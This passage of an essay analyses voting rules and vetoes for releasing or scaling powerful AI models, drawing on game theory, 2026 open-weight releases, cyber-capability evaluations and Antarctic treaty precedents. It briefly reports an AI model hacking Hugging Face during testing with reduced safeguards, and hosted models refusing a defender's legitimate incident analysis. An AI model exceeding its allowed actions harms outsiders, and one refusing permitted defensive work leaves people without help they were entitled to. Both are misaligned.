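Publishing a dangerous model is a natural candidate for a strict rule in this framework, because overruling an objection could be catastrophic. A strict rule also has appeal on grounds of fairness. Bouton and colleagues point out that when members know exactly what they want, a group that requires unanimity adopts only changes that leave nobody worse off. If a release would be worth 10 to each of four members and cost the fifth 5, the four can together pay the fifth 6 and everybody gains. Under majority rule, the four could release the model without paying anything.

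Agreement becomes much harder to reach near unanimity because each member's consent becomes indispensable, so every member can demand payment for it. Suppose a release is worth 10 to each of five members. If four approvals are enough, the other four can ignore a member who demands payment. If all five must approve, a member can pretend to be reluctant and demand up to 40, the others' entire gain. If two members each demand 25, the remaining three would have to pay 50 for a release worth 30 to them, and a release that everyone wants may fail.

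A safety veto makes such holdouts hard to recognise. A member who wants a trade concession or access to a rival's technology can say that the model needs more testing, and the others may be unable to tell whether the objection is honest. Requiring evidence for a refusal seems a better safeguard than forbidding members to accept anything in return for their approval. A ban would also prevent compensation for a member whom the release would really harm, and that member would then have good reason to refuse. An evidence requirement would allow compensation and make purely tactical objections harder.

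### Too many people who can say no

James Buchanan and Yong Yoon showed in *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000) that the harm done by holdouts mirrors the harm done by overusing a shared resource. Their example is a parking lot that becomes less useful to each driver as it fills up. In the tragedy of the commons, several people can each let drivers in, and the lot becomes overcrowded. In the tragedy of the anticommons, each driver needs permission from several people, who each charge a fee, and too few drivers park.

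In a simple version, let Q be the number of cars as a share of the number at which crowding makes parking worthless, so that each driver's benefit is 1 − Q. The total benefit, Q(1 − Q), is greatest when the lot is half full. If n people can each exclude drivers and set their fees separately, each charges 1/(n + 1), and use is 1/(n + 1). Each ignores the income that the others lose when a higher fee keeps drivers away. If n people can instead each bring in cars, use rises to n/(n + 1).

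| People with the right | Use if each can let cars in | Use if each can exclude | Share of the possible value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 89% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | 56% |
| 10 | 91% | 9% | 33% |

Overuse and underuse destroy equal amounts of value, and with enough people almost all of it is lost. Both result from self-interest, since everyone in the model judges the value of parking correctly. The unilateralist's curse and its reverse come from misjudgment instead. A veto held by many members who can charge for their consent would suffer from both self-interest and misjudgment.

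The model fits a continuing activity, such as licensing an AI model to many users, better than a single decision to publish. It also assumes that permission-holders never coordinate. If the five agreed on one total fee, they would charge half and recover the full value. A group that negotiates all its members' demands as one package should therefore lose less than one that makes a developer bargain with each member in turn.

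### The actor who wants the most

Martin Weitzman's *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) comes closest to describing the unilateralist's curse among members with different aims. It concerns solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere and may be cheap enough for a single country to carry out. Countries want different amounts of cooling, and if each can add to the total but not take away from it, the country that wants the most sets the level for everyone. Weitzman calls this country a free driver, in contrast to a free rider, who leaves others to pay for something they all want.

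In Weitzman's model, a country loses in proportion to the distance between the actual level and the one it wants. A unit too much may hurt more than a unit too little. If we call the ratio of these two losses R, raising the level by one unit benefits the world when the countries that want more outnumber those that don't by more than R to 1. The best rule is therefore to approve an increase only if the share of countries in favour exceeds

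R/(1 + R)

The required share of votes is a simple majority when R is 1, two thirds when R is 2, and 90% when R is 9. Weitzman shows that such a supermajority rule produces the level that is best for the countries together. In this model, a country has no reason to vote dishonestly, since a false vote can only move the level away from the one it prefers.

The table gives the total loss under each rule for five hypothetical countries whose preferred levels are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10.

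| Rule | Resulting level | Total loss, R = 1 | Total loss, R = 3 | Total loss, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 10 | 28 | 84 | 280 |
| Majority | 4 | 14 | 26 | 68 |
| Four of five | 2 | 16 | 20 | 34 |
| Unanimity | 0 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

With five members, unanimity is the best rule once R exceeds 4. In the earlier model, where members shared an aim and made independent errors, R had to exceed 149. The threshold was higher there because a lone refusal was probably a mistake, whereas here it comes from a country that the decision will really hurt. A veto is therefore easier to defend as protection for people with different interests than as a way of combining honest estimates.

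However, the required R grows with the number of members. In a group of n, unanimity is best only if R is above n − 1, so above 19 for a group of 20 and above 192 for all 193 members of the United Nations. Weitzman's rule also depends on losses growing in proportion to distance and on R being the same for every country. If a few countries face a disaster and the others only an inconvenience, counting votes equally gives the wrong answer, and the group would need to weight the votes or compensate the losers.

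A release is a yes-or-no choice, whereas Weitzman's model has a range of levels. But if a group treated limited access, public hosted access and open weights as successive levels, the formula would likewise require more approvals for the last step, where going too far does the most harm.

### A laboratory test of free driving

Anna Lou Abatayo, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues tested Weitzman's prediction in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020). Players in a laboratory game represented countries with different preferred temperatures and chose how much geoengineering to carry out. The experiment compared pairs of players with larger groups. In some games players could only cool the planet, and in others they could also counteract what other players had done.

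The players who wanted the most cooling drove the result. Total geoengineering was above the level best for the group, and the players together earned less than they could have. The any-one rule therefore does harm even when everyone knows exactly what they want, without the misjudgment that the unilateralist's curse requires.

The power to counteract others led to heavy losses and very unequal earnings rather than restoring the balance, as some players paid to cool the planet and others paid to warm it again. The losses were worse in the larger groups than in the pairs. Letting objecting members fight a decision after somebody has taken it seems a poor substitute for settling it beforehand. They would have even fewer ways to counteract the release of a model's weights.

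Players in this game had no vote, so the experiment supports having some collective rule but does not show that the rule should be unanimity. In Weitzman's model, a supermajority rule would be enough to remove most of the damage.

### When a veto works as intended

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's famous result is only a limited objection to a veto. It applies when members can't talk to each other and when they think the rule is too strict for the stakes, and even then the laboratory groups were better protected than the theory predicted. Holdouts are a more lasting problem, because discussion doesn't remove a member's interest in being paid for consent, and each additional member with a veto makes the problem worse.

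The case for a veto is strongest when one member can find a danger that outweighs everyone else's approval, or would lose much more than the others would gain. Breitmoser and Valasek's experiment gives another reason for a veto when members fear blame for approving. All three reasons favour a small group.

If members share an aim, honest discussion makes the choice of voting rule almost irrelevant. If they differ in how much risk they accept, a veto encourages those who accept more risk to hide bad test results, unless the others can inspect the tests. A group that wants a veto should therefore ensure that members can see one another's test records before it gives anyone that power, and should let members record a dissent without vetoing.

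## Whether AI release and scaling fit the model

The voting results apply to a group whose members all accept the rule, and the developers who can publish a powerful AI model are not such a group. They work in rival countries, their number changes every few months, and some would lose money under a veto. How well the curse describes them is largely an empirical question, and most of the useful evidence dates from 2026.

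Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for small chances of disaster, weakly regulated areas and new technologies. Researchers who experimented on dangerous flu viruses defended their work with reviews designed for ordinary laboratory risks, which may not be adequate for the risk of a pandemic. In the 1920s governments had no effective way to catch pollution, so there was no outside check on the designer of leaded petrol. Armstrong worries much less about ordinary markets, because society benefits when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people consider worthless. By this standard, a veto makes sense only for an AI model with some chance of causing extreme harm, and most models don't need one.

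### Who can publish a capable model

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, is good evidence that the leading American companies can't control publication by themselves. Axios reported that Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Commey, Moonshot offered hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised AI chips, which means many more people can download the weights than can run them.

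Between those dates, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. On 41 tasks exploiting flaws in Chrome's code engine, K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so in about 20. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

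AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

It is less clear whether open models are catching up in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a public closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model that matched it came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By this measure, the gap has moved up and down without clearly closing. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached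 the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their real lead is longer.

American companies also publish weights, but usually not for models that match the best closed ones. Amazon (2026) released its Ergo model on 1 December, 175 days behind on Raschka's measure. Ergo scored 65.4 on Amazon's own work tasks, which the company had kept out of training, compared with 85.3 for Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5.

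The number of actors in the curse's formula depends on how long a capability has existed. At first, perhaps one or two companies have it, and none publishes its weights. Half a year later, several more have it, and some of those publish as a matter of policy. Each additional company raises the chance of a wrongful release. Even if the first company withholds its weights, later companies will face the same choice.

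### How independent their judgments are

Developers who publish their models and those who refuse cluster by country. If each developer judged releases independently, the two groups should be scattered fairly randomly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the key open-weight releases of each year. All four in 2023 came from Meta or the French company Mistral. In 2025 only one of six was Western, OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the four listed for 2026 are all Chinese.

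Western companies seem to share a policy of publishing models that trail the frontier and keeping their best ones closed, which AI Frontiers called an "unspoken consensus" in August 2025. OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, its stronger closed model. Meta, long a defender of open models, delayed its largest one and cited new safety concerns.

Two companies can share a policy of withholding a model without sharing an error, since both may have correctly judged it dangerous or both may make their money from subscriptions. But a shared policy is some evidence that five Western developers provide fewer than five independent opinions. If the field consisted of a Western bloc and a Chinese bloc, and the developers within each bloc always made the same error, the chance of a wrongful release in the main example would be 29.2%, the figure for two actors. This would weaken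 the curse, but it would also make a vote among the developers less informative than a vote among the same number of independent ones.

Developers also share evidence. AISI and CAISI tested every model they compared on the same simulated company network, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. If these omissions make models look more dangerous than they are, everyone who relies on the test will make the same mistake of being too cautious.

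Developers also judge their releases against other models. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it trailed the best closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It removed hacking-related data from K3.1 Pro's training, and the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor.

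Such a standard links decisions that the unilateralist's curse model treats as separate. Each developer compares its release with earlier ones, so a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large increase that nobody would have approved at once. If the comparison includes closed models, as it did for OpenAI and as Moonshot's wording implies, the limit for open releases also rises whenever a closed developer trains something stronger. One mistaken release can then lead to others, even if the later developers correctly estimate the risk they add.

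### Commercial and national motives

The model's assumption that everyone wants what is best for the world is the one that fits AI worst. Commey describes a developer that maximises its profit minus only the share of the harm that it bears itself. Such a developer may withhold a model that the world would be better off having, because hosted access protects subscription income and keeps customers dependent. It may also publish too readily, because publication can win users and undercut a rival's paid product while others suffer the misuse.

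Suppose, in the main example, that publishing would cost each of four developers half a unit of profit and earn the fifth half a unit, and that each includes this gain or loss in its estimate of the model's value. For a model worth −1, each of the four now wrongly favours release 6.7% of the time and the fifth 30.9% of the time. The chance that somebody publishes is 47.6%, slightly less than the 57.8% for five disinterested developers. But the developers are no longer equally likely to publish. The fifth is almost five times as likely to do so as any of the others, and anyone who knows its business could have predicted that it would be the most likely.

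This makes the gentler remedies less useful. Asking the keenest actor to discount its own estimate works only if that actor wants to correct a mistake. A binding veto doesn't depend on goodwill, but a developer that profits from publishing has the least reason to join a group that can stop it.

Closed developers could also use a veto against their competitors. When Anthropic declined to sign the July letter on open weights, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, Axios reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that a ban on open models would shield companies like Anthropic from competition but denied that this was the aim. Outsiders can't easily check such a denial, and every refusal under a formal veto would raise the same suspicion.

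AI companies sometimes limit a release despite commercial pressure. As OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. It would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Investors may reward visible caution, so this is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if caution were expensive.

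National aims differ more deeply. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) argues that the United States should publish its own strong models because otherwise China will supply them to the rest of the world. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei says his greatest fear is that an authoritarian state will gain permanent military superiority through AI. Someone with that fear would see a Chinese release that narrows the American lead as a loss, while a Chinese official could see it as a success, without either of them being wrong about the facts.

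Between governments, then, Weitzman's model of countries that want different things fits better than the curse, which makes unanimity easier to justify in a small group. But a government could also refuse consent just to hold back a rival's industry. Hedlin suggests that this would be less of a problem if both countries had strong open models, because a joint safety standard would then restrict both comparably and China would have less reason to see it as an attempt to cripple its companies.

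### What outsiders do to a veto

A substitute is another route to a comparable capability, such as a rival's model, theft or independent development. If a substitute is coming, blocking a release only delays the capability.

In the earlier two-period example, a harmful model does 20 units of damage in its first year and 180 afterwards. If a group blocks it permanently but an outsider publishes an equally harmful model four to seven months later, the gap AISI measured in hacking, the block prevents only about 7 to 12 of the 200 units. Mistakenly blocking a good model also does less damage, because users get the outsider's model instead and lose only 0.3 to 0.6 of the 10 units of benefit. R stays at 20, so the best voting rule doesn't change, but the choice of rule matters far less.

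The outsider may also decide first. The table uses the main example again, with five members and a model worth −1, but adds outsiders who can each publish a comparable model based on their own estimate of its value.

| Outsiders | Members use any-one rule | Members use majority | Members use unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 64.5% | 18.5% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 70.2% | 31.4% | 29.2% |
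| 5 | 82.2% | 59.2% | 57.8% |

If one developer stays outside the group, the chance of a wrongful release under unanimity rises from 0.01% to 15.9%, only slightly below the 18.5% under majority rule. When a veto binds only the group's members, the most optimistic outsider can still release the model, so adding one more developer to the group can reduce the risk more than tightening the rule for existing members.

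Outsiders also affect which rule is best. The members' decision matters only if the outsider declines to publish, and an honest outsider's refusal is evidence of danger. If four members approve and one refuses, the outsider's refusal lowers the odds that the model is good from 149:1 to 28:1, so unanimity is the best rule when R is 28 or higher. This holds only if the outsider cares about the harm. An outsider that will publish regardless of the evidence provides no information, and the group's rule then makes no difference.

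### Who is delayed by withholding

A substitute for a withheld AI model rarely reaches everyone at the same time. Commey builds a model of release around this fact, with three kinds of user. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can steal or imitate the withheld model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, such as maintainers of widely used software, often have fewer ways to get a substitute than sophisticated adversaries do.

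Each group finds a substitute at a random time, with a constant rate λ per year. If the developer withholds the model, the chance that a group has a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Publication raises that chance to one, so the amount it adds is

e^(−λt)

The slower a group is to find a substitute, the more it gains from publication. Commey's illustrative rates for finding one are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 13 and 17 months on average. In the table, opportunists are assumed to have no substitute.

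| Group | Has a substitute after one year of withholding | Added by publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | 0% | 100 points |

Withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when adversaries gain access at a higher rate, as they do here. Withholding may then hold back defenders more than the attackers it is supposed to stop. This is the strongest point against a veto in the model, and it applies even if release is irreversible.

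Whether the developer should publish still depends heavily on how dangerous opportunists (unskilled attackers) become with a strong model. In the table, publication adds 50 points to defenders and 139 to attackers. If a point did as much harm in either kind of attacker's hands as it did good in a defender's, publication would be a clear mistake. If opportunists did only a tenth as much harm per point, the two sides would be almost equal, before counting any losses from being unable to recall the weights.

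The AI model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model, so publication benefits them more. In Commey's simplest version, faster substitution by adversaries always strengthens the case for publication, but severe opportunistic misuse or large irreversible losses can favour withholding however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

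Commey also compares four policies: controlled (hosted or gated) access, early access for defenders followed by publication, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. With the illustrative figures, early access for defenders comes out slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, publication with safeguards is best in 43.6%, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which inputs Commey chose to include, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases with narrower input ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

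Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but that seems wrong for the most common route, downloading a published model. When Moonshot published K3, both groups could download it on the same day. An adversary's head start has to come from theft, imitation or greater resources for running the model, and nobody has measured how large it is. AISI's figure of four to seven months is the gap between release dates, not the time a particular attacker would need to find a substitute.

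A group that votes on releases could still use the approach. Suppose one member objects because a hostile state might misuse the model, and the group learns that the state already has an equivalent. Commey shows that the state's capability then no longer affects the comparison, so the group weighs the benefit to defenders and other users against opportunistic misuse and any irreversible loss. The member's objection is no longer a reason to block the release, though concern about thousands of unskilled attackers might still be.

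### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Kimi K3 led to a public argument about these questions. Some American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and on 24 July dozens of companies replied with Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed later, according to Axios.

The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect threats and practice their response. Open weights also let many teams look for flaws and fix them. Closed models can be stolen or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and relying heavily on a few of them creates single points of failure.

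An incident that same month supports the point about defenders. Commey recounts how the model-sharing company Hugging Face investigated a break-in with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company first tried hosted models, but they refused to handle real attack commands. It then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private.

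The example shows that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but not that they need the strongest model or that everyone else must have it too. Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep a vetted model on their own computers without its developer publishing it. That would meet much of the need, though vetting would probably miss many small organisations and volunteer programmers.

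In the reply for Anthropic, Amodei rejects a ban on American businesses using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks and a ban would mainly protect American AI companies. But because nobody can withdraw published weights, Amodei wants mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. The results would settle whether openness adds danger. To be effective, the tests would have to be global and include China. Amodei thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which China also has an interest in preventing.

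The two sides agree that publication is irreversible but disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The answer could differ between fields. Software maintainers can sometimes repair a flaw soon after a model finds it, although the repair protects only those who install it. Developing a vaccine takes much longer, so the letter's argument is more persuasive about hacking than about biology.

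Neither side asks for a veto. Testing would give developers and governments shared evidence, which a group would need before it could vote sensibly, but someone would still have to decide what to do about a bad result. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

### Scaling is a different decision

Training a stronger model doesn't give anyone else access to it. If the developer dislikes the result, it can stop the run or delete the weights, and its rivals have no more capability than before. In that simple case, two premises of the argument fail, because the act is reversible and one developer's act doesn't decide for the others.

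Several consequences of a run are harder to undo.

| Consequence of a training run | Can the developer reverse it? | How it can affect others |
|---|---|---|
| A set of weights | Yes, unless someone has copied them | Theft |
| Knowledge of which methods work | No | Staff who move, publications, imitation |
| Discoveries the model makes | No, although the developer can keep them secret | Disclosure, or misuse by an insider |
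| Harm the model does during tests | No | Direct damage to outsiders |
| Outputs that rivals use for training | No | Stronger rival models |

Models have already caused harm during tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July, a break-in that Hugging Face later investigated with GLM-5.2. OpenAI said that it could have reacted sooner. Commey adds that the main source of the breach was an internal research model, which OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards. A veto over publication would not have prevented the break-in.

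The last row of the table requires some form of access as well as training. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. In its statement, Anthropic blames large-scale distillation for bringing Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. The July signatories describe distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and want the law to deal only with its misuse. Either way, a developer that trains a stronger model and sells hosted access to it may shorten the time before someone else publishes a comparable one. Rivals don't have to follow, but those that hold back will face a stronger competitor.

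The two-period example gives a rough idea of how strict a rule for scaling should be. Suppose a harmful run costs 20 if the developer notices within a year and deletes the model, and 200 if the harm spreads beyond recall. A mistaken block delays a good model by a year and costs 1. If c is the chance that a harmful run turns out to be irreversible, R is

20 + 180c

Five members with independent errors should require unanimity only when c is above about 72%. Below that, four approvals should be enough to go ahead. If their errors have the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, they should require unanimity even when c is zero, and they shouldn't start the run at all once c passes about 10%. A veto over scaling is therefore easiest to defend when developers share blind spots and have good reason to think they could contain a bad result.

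The membership problem is in one respect easier for scaling than for release, because anyone with a copy of a model can publish it, including a thief, but only an organisation with a great deal of computing power can train one at the frontier. Hedlin cites an estimate that 75% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. A small group of countries could therefore cover most potential frontier runs, at least until better methods let others train frontier models with fewer chips. Commey points out that export controls on chips can slow an outsider's future training but can't stop it from publishing weights it has already trained.

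Scaling is also harder to govern because a training run may be secret, whereas a published model is visible at once. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. A veto over scaling can't work unless members can detect runs that nobody has proposed to them.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Discoveries made by unreleased models raise the same question of disclosure. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing models they had not released. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government, restricted access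 to the findings, and are not publishing their methods.

This case fits the unilateralist's curse better than most model releases do. At least two organisations have dangerous information that either could publish alone and nobody could take back. Both have withheld it so far, and they consult the government about what to disclose and when, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Nobody has described a formal veto, but the government's advice may have a similar effect if it carries as much weight as it appears to.

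Anthropic has not withheld every such result. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company announced a theoretical attack on standards designed for the quantum era, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. Anthropic seems to decide what to publish based on whether anyone could use the finding against a real system. This criterion is sensible, but a company could honestly misjudge a finding, and two companies with similar findings could apply the criterion differently.

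A warning can also help attackers, because someone who knows that a weakness exists has a reason to look for it, even without knowing the method. Caputo and colleagues describe the difficulty of alerting the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. On 2 December the US National Security Agency called for a faster move to the new standards and cited private disclosures from AI companies. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was.

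Withholding does much less harm here than it does with model weights. A bank can replace its old cryptography without knowing how the attack works, so defenders get most of the benefit from the warning alone. With an open model, the useful and dangerous abilities come in the same file. Wrongly blocking the full cryptographic method would mainly delay researchers, which makes R high and a strict rule easier to defend.

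The secret may not last, however. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, and they said in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a foreign laboratory makes the same discovery, no agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI will bind it. The companies are therefore moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. A hold on publication could end once most of the internet has done the same, because publishing the method will then do little harm.

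## The record of consensus rules and of unilateral acts

Some of the longest-running evidence on rules that let one member block a decision comes from diplomacy, where many bodies decide by consensus. Under consensus, a proposal usually passes unless a member formally objects, so a member with mild doubts can stay silent. Antarctica is the most useful case because single refusals there have stopped both mining and conservation.

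Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. Seven of them claimed territory on the continent and the other five recognised no claims, so under majority rule the claimants could have outvoted the rest. The treaty requires consensus instead. The Institute for China-America Studies' *Soft Consensus, Hard Stalemates* describes how this rule has protected equality among the parties while letting any one of them delay or block a measure. That protection may be why some countries join at all, which matters because a strict rule achieves little if the people most likely to act stay outside it, as the earlier figures on outsiders showed.

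### How two refusals led to a mining ban

The Antarctic Treaty did not regulate mining. After six years of negotiation, 33 countries agreed on a minerals convention in Wellington on 2 June 1988. Waller (1989), in *Death of a Treaty*, cites an estimate of up to 45 billion barrels of oil off western Antarctica, although nobody had found a deposit worth exploiting.

The *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* comes very close to an asymmetric veto. Its members needed consensus to open an area to mining, but only a three-quarters majority to close one or to adopt a measure to protect the environment. One country could therefore keep an area closed, but in a full meeting of 20 countries it would have taken six to stop a protective measure. If a country objected to opening an area, the chairman had to bring together the members most directly interested and look for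 a compromise.

The veto covered only the decision to open an area. Companies could prospect beforehand without the members' permission, and a country unhappy with the explanation it received needed five others to call a meeting. Once an area was open, a ten-member committee would handle the permits. Environmental groups complained that the full membership could only ask this committee to reconsider a permit.

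The convention could not take effect until 16 countries had ratified it, including the United States, the Soviet Union and all seven claimants, so any one of those nine could block it. France withdrew its support in April 1989, and on 22 May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign. A New Zealand press report from that June, *Ice convention ‘closes a gap’*, said that France and Australia's stand "effectively vetoes" the agreement. Nineteen countries signed the convention but none ratified it, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

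The refusals alone did not protect Antarctica, because countries were holding back from mining only under an informal moratorium that they had linked to progress in the talks. Chris Beeby, the New Zealander who chaired the negotiations, warned that Australia's decision could endanger the moratorium. He thought the convention already prohibited mining for as long as anyone objected. Two of Hawke's ministers had backed the convention as the only way to prevent unregulated mining. Hawke was taking a risk, although Waller notes that Australia did not rule out accepting the convention if nothing better could be agreed.

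Hawke and his French counterpart, Michel Rocard, proposed a complete ban instead. The United States and Britain opposed the plan at a meeting in Paris in October 1989, but the countries later agreed to a ban. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*, they negotiated in four sessions from November 1990, adopted the Protocol on 4 October 1991 and brought it into force on 14 January 1998. The Protocol prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

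So the veto blocked a weaker agreement, but the ban needed everybody's consent. That consent owed much to persuasion. The explorer Jacques Cousteau's foundation collected a million signatures in France, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in March 1989 probably made drilling near the pole harder to defend. Countries also gave up little by agreeing to the ban. The same New Zealand report quoted one of the convention's defenders, a Dr Wilkniss, who expected no mining for 20 or even 50 years in any case. In the earlier terms, a wrongful block would have done very little harm, which made R high. Withholding a good AI model, by contrast, deprives its users of some benefit from the first day.

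Until 2048, lifting the ban on Antarctic mining requires the unanimous agreement of the consultative parties, the countries with a vote in Antarctic decisions, so any one of them can block it. After that, any of them can call a review conference, and a majority that includes three quarters of the countries that were consultative parties in 1991 could adopt a change. The change would take effect only after three quarters of the consultative parties had ratified it, including every one of the 1991 parties. A legal system for controlling mining would also have to exist before the ban could be lifted.

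The Protocol lets any party give notice and leave if an adopted change has not taken effect within three years. A country that badly wants to mine could use another country's veto as its reason to withdraw.

### How the same rule blocks marine reserves

A separate body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), manages the seas around Antarctica. Its 27 members, including the European Union, decide by consensus. In 2009 it committed to a system of marine protected areas. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, reports that the commission has created only two in the 17 years since, around the South Orkney Islands and in the Ross Sea. Pending proposals would protect 26% of the Southern Ocean.

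Walters (2026), in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name*, reports that China and Russia have blocked most proposals for some 15 years. The latest talks, in Hobart, ended on 30 October 2026 with no new reserves, for the tenth year in a row, and no revised rules for catching krill, the small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*).

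Conflicting interests, including fishing, explain this stalemate better than honest misjudgment does. Misjudgment alone could produce a similar stalemate. If 27 members judged independently and each was right 84.1% of the time, all of them would approve a worthwhile reserve less than 1% of the time. But random errors would lead different countries to object each year, and the main objectors have stayed the same.

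Those interests can also make a bargain possible. *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica* (De Augustinis, 2026) reported in May that the two countries had been promoting a package that would raise krill catches and create a long-sought reserve. A single Norwegian company took 52% of the 2025 catch. China also brought its own proposal for a reserve to the October talks. According to a statement by the campaign group Antarctica2030, reproduced in Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026), key members will meet again before the 2027 session to work on a reserve off the Antarctic Peninsula together with new krill rules. Campaigners have an incentive to sound hopeful, but China and Russia both consented to the Ross Sea reserve in 2016.

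Consensus also restrains the fishing countries. A precautionary threshold caps the total krill catch. In 2026 the fleet reached it on 12 August, and the fishery closed more than three months early for the second year running, according to *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026). China and Norway cannot raise the cap while another member objects. The cap is still in force, but a companion measure that spread the catch over several areas, to keep the fleet from taking too much in one place, has lapsed. That measure had an expiry date, and in 2024 the members failed to agree on renewing it. More of the catch can now come from the waters where penguins and whales feed.

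Under a consensus rule, an expiry date can therefore make disagreement either stop an activity or remove limits on it. In the AI chip scheme described earlier, the chips stop working if the approvers fail to renew the rules, so disagreement halts the activity. In the krill fishery, disagreement let limits on fishing lapse. The Ross Sea reserve has the same weakness, because it ends after 35 years unless the members agree to continue it.

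Unanimity can also hold up a measure that everyone has accepted in principle. In 2005 the Antarctic countries agreed on rules about who pays for environmental emergencies, but the rules take effect only after every country that was a consultative party at the time approves them. According to the Wilson Center, nine had not done so as of 2024, so the rules were still not in force. Some of the delay may be due to slow legislatures, but under unanimity a member that is slow to approve the rules blocks them just as much as one that opposes them.

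### Export controls and disarmament

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a closer parallel to AI. Its 42 members, which include Russia but not China, agree by consensus on lists of weapons and of civilian technologies with military uses. Each member then applies the lists through its own export laws. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the members have agreed on few significant additions, even though chipmaking and quantum computing have changed quickly.

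Members that wanted new controls adopted them separately. Britain added quantum and semiconductor technologies to its own list in April 2024. In September that year the United States introduced similar controls and exempted many exports to countries with equivalent rules. In September 2025 the European Commission updated the EU list to include items Wassenaar had not adopted.

National export controls worked better than complete deadlock, because a country can tighten its own controls without other countries' agreement. But countries acted at different times, so a buyer refused by one could try another that had not yet acted. This remedy is even more limited for AI weights, because one developer's stricter standard doesn't stop a rival from releasing its own model.

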